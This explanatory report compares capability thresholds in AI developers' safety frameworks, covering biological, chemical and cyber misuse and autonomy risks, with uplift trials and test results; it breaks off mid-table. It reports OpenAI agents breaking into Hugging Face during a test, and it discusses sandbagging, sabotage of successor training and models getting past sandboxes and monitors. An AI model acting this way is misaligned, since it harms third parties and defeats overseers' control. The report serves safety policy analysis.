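# Misuse-capability thresholds and autonomy thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

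## What a capability threshold is and how the three frameworks are built

In frontier AI safety frameworks, the companies that build the most capable AI models name the severe risks they watch for and the safeguards they intend to apply. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI capability at which a developer calls for stronger safeguards. Some thresholds concern the help a model gives to people who want to do harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Others concern what AI systems could do or bring about themselves, such as escaping human control or taking over the work of AI research.

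METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised to write their own at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, and nine of those policies included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

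Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest text of the three, at version 2 from 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it, after its model Astra had come near a critical threshold for cyber capability. (In the breach, in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.)

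### If a capability, then a safeguard

In all three frameworks, the developer promises to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular capability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual sequence. A developer identifies the key risks, sets thresholds for them, tests whether a model has reached one, and adds safeguards if it has and could otherwise enable serious harm. This lets a company put off expensive precautions until a model is dangerous enough to need them, while making the promise before there is a finished product to protect.

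On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cyber capability and therefore required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet that threshold.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of judgment. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores, but a group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes the decision from all the evidence and can first ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical levels so that a model does not reach a Critical level unnoticed between rounds of testing. Anthropic no longer tries to specify the decisive tests in advance. It asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and concedes that developers may differ a lot on what counts as a good argument. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance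 Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy regulators, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

The "then" also varies. Since version 3 in February 2026, Anthropic has separated the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It does not commit to following those recommendations on its own, because it fears that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI now ties safeguards to stages of use as well as to thresholds. As OpenAI explained on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, meaning use inside the company, and another before release to outsiders.

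### The five elements of a threshold

OpenAI has two threshold levels: High, for capabilities that amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that open new ones. Its High threshold for biology and chemistry is a convenient example.

- **Who acts:** a novice, whom OpenAI describes as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
- **What the model contributes:** meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
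- **The baseline:** what the same novice could manage with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.
- **The severity of harm:** more frequent chemical or biological terrorism, on a scale that OpenAI's general definition of severe harm fixes.
- **The response:** tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before the model goes to outside users.

A misuse threshold is a capability threshold that a developer defines by how much a model helps people cause harm. This help is called uplift, which is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm they can do, compared with a stated baseline without the model.

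Changing any one element changes how capable a model must be to reach the threshold. For novel weapons, Anthropic replaces the novice with a team that has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Such a team needs much less help with the basics, so the model has to supply the expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The three developers measure uplift against fixed baselines. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If a developer instead compared its model with rivals' current models, measured uplift would shrink toward zero as the rivals caught up, however dangerous the whole field had become. Rivals' models can still affect how a developer responds when its own model reaches a threshold. Google reasons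 that a release adds little risk if equally capable models are already public with few safeguards, and OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under stated conditions, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection.

Autonomy thresholds concern self-replication, loss of control and automated AI research, and developers define them by what AI systems could themselves do or bring about. The same five elements apply, but their contents differ. In Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, the actor is the AI system, most likely one that works inside an AI company and has a chance to tamper with its successors' training. Uplift in the ordinary sense does not apply, because there is no attacker whose success could be compared with and without the model. For automated research, the baseline is a rate of progress. Anthropic looks for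 AI progress at double the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions, and OpenAI's Critical level includes a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The required response also differs, because the danger can begin before any release. Google requires deployment safeguards for misuse only when outsiders get access to a model, but for its autonomy thresholds it also requires them for high-risk internal deployment.

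Misuse and autonomy thresholds overlap more than their names suggest. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is a misuse threshold, yet it covers a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws without human intervention. OpenAI also warns that a model with High cyber capability and the ability to act alone over long periods could get past the company's own sandboxes and monitors. Automated research belongs with the autonomy thresholds, but much of the harm could come through people who steal or misuse the resulting models.

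### The current thresholds, and the gaps between them

Google calls its thresholds for severe harm Critical Capability Levels and its thresholds for significant but lesser harm Tracked Capability Levels. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer | Threshold | Family | Capability in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons | Misuse | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential |
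| Anthropic | Novel chemical/biological weapons | Misuse | Stands in for scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Autonomy | Could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D in key domains | Autonomy | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress |
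| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Misuse | Helps novices create known threats |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Misuse | Lets experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Misuse | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Misuse | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a high-level goal |
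| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Autonomy | Equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, Critical | Autonomy | Fully automates AI research, or yields a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time |
| Google | CBRN uplift (Tracked) | Misuse | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift, with a material risk of significant harm |
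| Google | CBRN uplift 1 (Critical) | Misuse | Gives the same actors uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Google | Cyber uplift 1 (Critical) | Misuse | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Google | Harmful manipulation 1 (Critical, exploratory) | Misuse | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness (Tracked) | Autonomy | Google cannot rule out that the model significantly undermines human control |
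| Google | ML R&D acceleration 1 (Critical) | Autonomy | Use of the model has sped AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| Google | ML R&D automation 1 (Critical) | Autonomy | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly equal cost |

None of Anthropic's four rows covers cyberattack, nuclear weapons or manipulation, so no level of cyber capability triggers anything under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The omission of cyberattack is the most surprising, since the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, wrote in February 2026 that every member firm had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic does still assess cyber risk under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to comply with the Californian law and which also covers CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. In June,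 Anthropic (2026) also listed offensive cyber operations among the risks it wants legislation to address.

The *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for nuclear weapons, manipulation or loss of control as such. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, addresses all three. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It still describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

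Google covers the widest range of misuse but has only one Critical level per subject, so it has no equivalent of OpenAI's step from helping novices with known agents to helping experts with new ones. None of the three developers has a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, an AI system's ability to survive, copy itself, gain resources and resist shutdown without human help. OpenAI comes closest, listing the subject among its Research Categories, which are areas it studies but does not yet track with High and Critical levels.

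### How severe the harm must be

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk without numbers, as the gravest harm that advanced AI might do, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. That description alone sets a far higher threshold than OpenAI's. For novel weapons, however, Anthropic adds a benchmark of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, which is well above OpenAI's minimum and well below human extinction. Google gives no figure for either significant or severe harm, so an outsider cannot tell where one ends and the other begins.

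Regulators' definitions set a much lower minimum for harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document, covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. The dollar figure is over a hundred times smaller than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, which contains OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s definition but not the *Preparedness Framework*'s, unless it also did enormous economic damage.

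The comparison depends on both the size of the harm and whether humans keep control afterward. One-off damage is large harm from a single attack or episode, after which humans remain in control. An engineered pandemic could kill millions and still be one-off damage in this sense. Lasting disempowerment, which might begin without any deaths, is a state in which humans have lost control over AI systems and cannot regain it.

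One-off damage alone is enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but lasting disempowerment alone may not be, because the definition counts casualties and financial losses. A loss of control would meet it only once it caused one of these. OpenAI does, however, name the loss of human control as a danger of self-improvement.

One-off damage can also meet Anthropic's general definition, but only if it is large enough to destabilise global systems. The threshold for misaligned AI instead concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A model could therefore reach it before anything has visibly gone wrong, and an isolated accident, however costly, would not be the outcome it describes.

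Google's misuse levels could cover one-off damage, but this depends on the missing figures. Google places its Stealth and Situational Awareness level, the one that refers to undermining human control, in the lower, Tracked tier because it marks the point where misalignment risks may begin to arise. Google expects those risks to reach severe scale only once models substantially accelerate or automate AI research.

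### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

Before a risk can have a High or Critical threshold, OpenAI has to make it a Tracked Category. It applies five criteria, which it says Meta's framework partly inspired:

1. *Plausible.* There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* The harm could reach the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
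4. *Net new.* Nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, with those actors or at that cost, using existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* The harm strikes at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it from following.

Dangers that break down into test questions meet the "measurable" criterion more easily. Biological weapons break down fairly well, and OpenAI tests whether a model supplies sensitive information at five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Nuclear weapons are harder to test because the essential knowledge is classified, and OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It placed them in the Research Categories, although few harms are more severe. It also placed autonomous replication there because it judged the threat models immature.

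The criterion has a sound basis, because a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger a safeguard. But it ranks risks partly by how well developed their tests are, and it works poorly when the model may undermine the test. Sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety evaluation than in real use, is also only a Research Category.

The criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" favours tracking sudden attacks and runaway processes over harms that build up slowly and that people could partly undo. Persuasion is an obvious example of the slower kind. OpenAI removed it from the tracked list in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria but not which one it failed, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond too but denied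 that this excuses the developer, and he pointed out that OpenAI's first version had a Critical level for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act. Google kept a threshold for manipulation but cited the "lower velocity" of the harm as a reason against very costly security.

Self-improvement met the fifth criterion as an "irremediable" risk. OpenAI argued that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences that nobody could reverse. OpenAI also counted this hard-to-track risk as measurable, which suggests that the criteria leave plenty of room for judgement. A gradual loss of human control is even harder to classify. It would qualify if it were irreversible, but while it was happening people might disagree about whether it could still be reversed.

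OpenAI has since proposed a threshold that is very easy to measure but isn't tied to a specific harm. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company called on 30 November 2026 for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measure is perplexity, which is based on how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text and doesn't identify a potential attacker, target or weapon. OpenAI's argument for a general limit is that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

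## Thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons are the only kind of misuse for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds, and each company has two. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 (non-novel weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons) in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The table below compares all six thresholds element by element.

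| Threshold | Who acts | What the model contributes | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | None stated | Serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replaces a scarce, world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
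| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | The tools of 2021 | More frequent attacks by non-state groups |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or completes the production cycle itself | None stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google, Tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in set scenarios | No generative AI | Significant but not severe |
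| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in set scenarios | No generative AI | Added expected harm at severe scale |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold, but a model could meet one without the other. High covers only help with creating a threat, while CB-1 also covers help with using it. A model that helped novices make a dangerous substance but didn't help with any later step might therefore meet High without meeting CB-1. But High requires that the help "enable" the novice, whereas CB-1 requires only that it be significant. Google classifies attackers by their resources rather than their training, so its levels cover a poorly funded scientist, whom OpenAI would not call a novice.

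None of OpenAI's wording clearly covers an expert who wants to make a known weapon faster, since High covers novices and the expert half of Critical covers new threats. In the tiers OpenAI wrote for regulators, a model that only "lowers barriers to experts" belongs in the lowest tier. Skilled users are still a practical concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, though their misuse does not establish how much Claude helped them.

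OpenAI's tiers also roughly show where ordinary help ends and High begins. Step-by-step guidance with specific parameters can still fall in the lowest tier if it adds little to what a search engine offers. The next tier, which has the same definition as High, begins when the model's answers resemble a conversation with a specialist, contain information a layperson would struggle to find, and let the user fix problems. The evidence for chemical weapons is less direct because OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category.

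### Anthropic's revision of May 2026

Until May 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for novel weapons at significant help to actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the wording that took effect on 26 May, the team is well resourced, and the model has to replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise need to recruit, which is a more demanding standard than significant help. The harm requirement is now less demanding, because the potential damage only has to match that of COVID-19.

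The change makes the threshold harder for some models to meet and easier for others. A model that saves an expert team months of work on an extremely deadly agent, but cannot do the hardest part of the design, could have met the old threshold and would probably miss the new one. A model that can do the hardest part for an agent about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet the new threshold but would have missed the old one. Anthropic (2026) explained the change only briefly, saying it was meant to "better track the threat model of concern".

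The revised threshold is based on the assumption that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to new weapons. If the main barrier were materials or weapons testing, a model could match a leading specialist's knowledge and still fall short of CB-2, because Anthropic requires that the team be able to complete every step from design to use. Whether a model has reached CB-2 therefore depends partly on facts about laboratories and supply chains that can't be learned by evaluating the model.

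### Why there are two thresholds

The basic idea behind uplift fits in one line:

$$\text{added expected harm} = N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of people or teams who try to carry out an attack, *p₀* is each one's chance of success without the model, *p₁* is the chance with it, and *D* is the harm from each successful attack. The next table gives invented numbers for two models, one that helps many unskilled people and one that helps a few skilled teams.

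| | Many unskilled actors | A few skilled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number who try | 200 | 4 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Added expected deaths** | **4,000** | **4,000** |

The two models do the same expected harm, but the one in the left-hand column triples a novice's chances, while the one in the right-hand column improves an expert team's chances by only a tenth. A test that caught one could easily miss the other. A company that watched only for help to novices, for example, would have no reason to worry about a model that helps only experts. This is the main argument for having two thresholds, a lower one for helping many people with known weapons and a higher one for helping a few people with worse weapons.

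Outcomes can also differ greatly when the averages are equal. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 novices succeeds rises from about 18% to 45%. For the four teams, the chance rises from 3.9% to 4.3%, but a single success kills a million people. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that this sort of misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse and the company can then withdraw the model. That argument is reasonable for the novices but much weaker for the skilled teams, because the first misuse that anyone notices might be the pandemic.

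The same post criticizes High more sharply for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" could describe any share in that range. In the invented example, with 200 people trying and 10,000 deaths per success, enabling 0.01% of them would add 200 expected deaths and enabling all of them would add two million, assuming everyone who could make the weapon also managed to use it.

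The formula simplifies by holding the number of attackers and the harm per successful attack constant. A model that made an attack look easy might also lead more people to try, and one that helped design a more harmful agent would increase the harm per successful attack. The CB-2 and Critical thresholds are mostly about this increase in harm.

### How the baseline changes the result

The choice of baseline determines *p₀* and therefore the measured uplift. Suppose the same 200 novices have a 0.3% chance of success with a new model, whatever the baseline. This figure and the other chances below are invented.

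| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021, or no generative AI | 0.10% | 4,000 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 0.15% | 3,000 |
| A rival's current model | 0.28% | 400 |

The public faces the same danger in all three rows, which differ only in how much of that danger the developer attributes to its own model.

OpenAI's baseline and Google's give the same answer in this table, but they could diverge over time. OpenAI's is fixed at the tools of 2021, while Google's, a world without generative AI, changes as scientists publish new methods and laboratory services get cheaper. If such changes made it easier to make a weapon, the difference would count as uplift from the model under OpenAI's baseline but not under Google's. The 2021 baseline is therefore more cautious, but no experiment can reproduce it exactly because nobody can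 give volunteers the internet of 2021.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which Beam's developer tested whether novices wrote better plans for a biological attack with an early version of Beam than with Kimi K3, another company's model. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and it covered only one biological agent. Even a large trial of this design would not show how much more dangerous a novice becomes with either model than with neither.

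### What trials of uplift have found

A developer can ask a model questions and have experts grade the answers, which costs little but doesn't test a person using the model. An uplift trial compares what volunteers achieve with the model to what others achieve with only the baseline tools. Most published trials have tested only written plans or work on a computer.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with very little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, which is close to Google's baseline. Everyone worked alone, without a protocol, on five tasks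 that together model the work of producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group looked better on some other measures. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), they did so about six days sooner, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

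Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The tripling assumed in the invented example lies just outside that interval. For the example's 200 novices and their 0.1% chance of success, the estimate would mean 840 added deaths, with a range from 520 fewer deaths to 3,240 more. These figures only illustrate how much the trial left uncertain, because completing a laboratory task is different from carrying out an attack.

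The trial was weaker than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would face those obstacles, but might also get help from AI overcoming them.

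Strong models may have helped so little because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean, which is hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models' mistakes may also explain the result. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the cloning task, where models often proposed the wrong genetic sequences and reagents.

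Which explanation is right matters for the thresholds. If the result came mostly from bad advice, it could be out of date within a year or two, because better models will make fewer mistakes. It should last longer if tacit knowledge was the main reason, at least until models can watch someone work and correct their mistakes. The trial began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and no later model was available before August 2025, so the trial is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

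AI has had much larger effects on tasks done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, trials of novices will tend to understate the uplift for the people Anthropic has in mind in CB-1, who have a science degree.

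In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to define in advance what would count as uplift. They used the same elements as the frameworks. The actors in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject, and the baseline was ordinary internet search. The scenarios involved attacks meant to cause 100 or more casualties, far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. To count as uplift, a model's effect had to be statistically significant and large enough to matter.

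Some participants used the model to write an attack plan from the start. Others first wrote a plan without it, and some of them later used the model to revise their plans. This let Gupta and colleagues measure the model's help with creating a plan separately from its help with improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They sometimes rated the model-assisted instructions as equal to an expert's, yet the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. So a model can give expert-quality instruction on biology or chemistry without measurably improving novices' plans. Developers who infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers may overestimate it.

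An older planning trial by RAND also found no significant effect. It compared only 15 teams and used models available in summer 2023, according to Gupta and colleagues.

None of this helps much in assessing CB-2 or the expert half of Critical. Anthropic has in mind a few hundred leading specialists worldwide, too few for a large trial, and fully testing whether a team could develop a new weapon would require the team to develop one. Developers will have to judge whether a model has reached these thresholds from indirect evidence, such as how well it predicts the results of unpublished experiments.

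### What the developers have decided about their models

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a browser and a command line for its user. OpenAI treated the launch as High in the biological and chemical domain and activated the safeguards for that level. It did this as a precaution, acknowledging in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The decision fits OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out.

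Anthropic's policy leads to similar caution. From October 2024, Anthropic required itself to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, so an inconclusive test counted against the model. Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining the CB-1 protections, such as classifiers and access controls, and to extending them to more kinds of use if a model reaches CB-2.

OpenAI made its decision about ChatGPT agent while Hong's volunteers were still in the laboratory. Seven months later, the trial showed no significant benefit from AI. That result is compatible with OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out meaningful help to novices, and the trial could not rule it out either, since its estimate was consistent with AI more than doubling success on a typical task.

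Expected harm is another reason to act before the evidence is available. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its model has the effect on novices in the invented example, the expected toll is still 400 deaths, which could easily outweigh the harm of refusing some legitimate questions from biologists. Trials are also slow, and by the time researchers publish the results, the developer has usually released a better model.

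When a company classifies a model as "High" as a precaution, outsiders learn more about the company's doubts than about the model, because the label does not mean that the company has watched novices succeed. Precaution is much less disruptive at High than at Critical, where OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore has a strong commercial reason to demand better evidence at Critical, where trials are also hardest to run.

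### What the human still has to do

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. It matters little to most of these definitions, because a person does the long task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, volunteers with AI worked for up to 39 sessions and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They had to remember the goal, notice failures, handle the samples and start again. A model could give them valuable help through a series of short answers even if it could not work alone for an hour.

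The same holds for High, CB-1 and both of Google's levels, which all describe help to a human attacker. CB-2 is slightly different because a model might need to sustain a long piece of design work to replace a leading specialist, and a longer time horizon would probably help with that. But the team would still run the project and do the laboratory work, and many short consultations might suffice if the answers were good enough.

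The clear exception is the second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which a model also reaches if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". The threat doesn't have to be new; a regulated one is enough. The model has to persist through the work as the volunteers did in the trial, and machines have to do the manual work, so whether a model can do this depends partly on the state of laboratory automation. In OpenAI's even broader example for its matching tier, a model also acquires the materials and deploys the result.

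Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one, or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. The article describes AI making attacks easier for humans as the more immediate danger, and most of the thresholds also emphasize this danger.

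OpenAI has nevertheless begun to publish tests that bear on the exception. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. In the simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and plan how to check the results. A poor score would be good evidence that a model is below this part of Critical, but a high score would be harder to interpret because a simulation can leave out the contaminated samples and failed procedures that caused most of the people in the real laboratory to fail.

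## Thresholds for cyberattack capability

An AI model can carry out much of a cyberattack using only a computer, including reading a program's code, looking for flaws and trying out an attack. Developers can therefore test a model on the task itself, whereas for biological weapons, which require materials and laboratory work, they mostly test its advice. Because a model can do so much of a cyberattack itself, a threshold for how much it helps attackers quickly becomes a threshold for what it can do alone.

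### Why an autonomous attack still counts as misuse

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI is concerned that familiar attacks could become numerous enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

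A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) in many hardened critical systems and develop working exploits for them "without human intervention". It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI fears that a single actor could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

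Neither threshold specifies who the attacker is. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber also lacks the dated baseline that its High threshold for biology has, and refers only to "existing" bottlenecks. OpenAI published this wording in 2025. If criminals adopt AI tools widely, fewer bottlenecks will exist in 2027, and a developer could argue that its new model removes hardly any of those that remain.

OpenAI can still treat these as misuse thresholds because a person chooses the target. An attack is misuse whether the attacker supervises every step or gives the model one instruction and leaves the rest to it. OpenAI has a separate Research Category, Long-range Autonomy, for a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack "without being directed by a human".

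Working unaided is clearly different in principle from working undirected, but a model needs nearly the same skills for both. When OpenAI planned its safeguards for Astra, it considered both malicious users and a misaligned model that causes cyber harm that no user intended. The second danger was no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. A single capability threshold now has to cover both dangers.

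A model that can operate unaided also makes deliberate misuse more dangerous, because the supply of willing experts no longer limits the number of attacks. One person can launch as many attacks as they can pay to run. In the formula for expected harm used for biological weapons, unaided operation raises both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds.

### One level at Google and none at Anthropic

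Google's only cyber threshold, Cyber uplift level 1, covers models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. The definition does not mention autonomy, so a model could reach the level by conducting an entire attack or by giving good advice to thousands of mediocre hackers. The second case is harder to place in OpenAI's scheme, because both of its examples at the High level involve automation.

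Google's broader wording is also harder to test. An evaluator can check whether a model broke into a browser, but deciding whether the model adds expected harm at severe scale also requires estimating how many people would use it for attacks, which targets they would choose and how quickly those targets would recover. Google also has no Tracked level for cyber, so a model that created a risk of significant but not severe cyber harm would reach no threshold.

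Anthropic gives no specific reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for leaving out cyberattacks. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and will deal with other legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic may think that cyberattacks by human users would usually fall short of its description of catastrophic risk, but this is only an inference.

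According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post about the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic said at the time that "Cyber Operations" capabilities "require significant investigation". The policy's changelog does not record the outcome.

Cyber capability could still matter for Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, since a model good at breaking into systems has more ways to commit sabotage. But that threshold would not cover a criminal who used Claude to shut down a power grid.

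### What the tests have measured

Anthropic's models have done well on tests of cyberattack capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates frontier models with a simulated 32-step attack on a network that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

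Ten attempts are too few to measure progress over a month. The 95% interval for the first result runs from about 7% to 65%, and for the second from about 26% to 88%, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance. Both results still show that a model can sometimes complete a long chain of steps.

Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Evaluators sometimes report the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, which is a sensible standard for work that an employer has to rely on, but an attacker may need only one success. Detection limits the attacker, because a failed attempt can alert the target and spoil the next one.

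OpenAI's tests of Astra included harder targets. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. The security company Irregular ran the last two tests in this table.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
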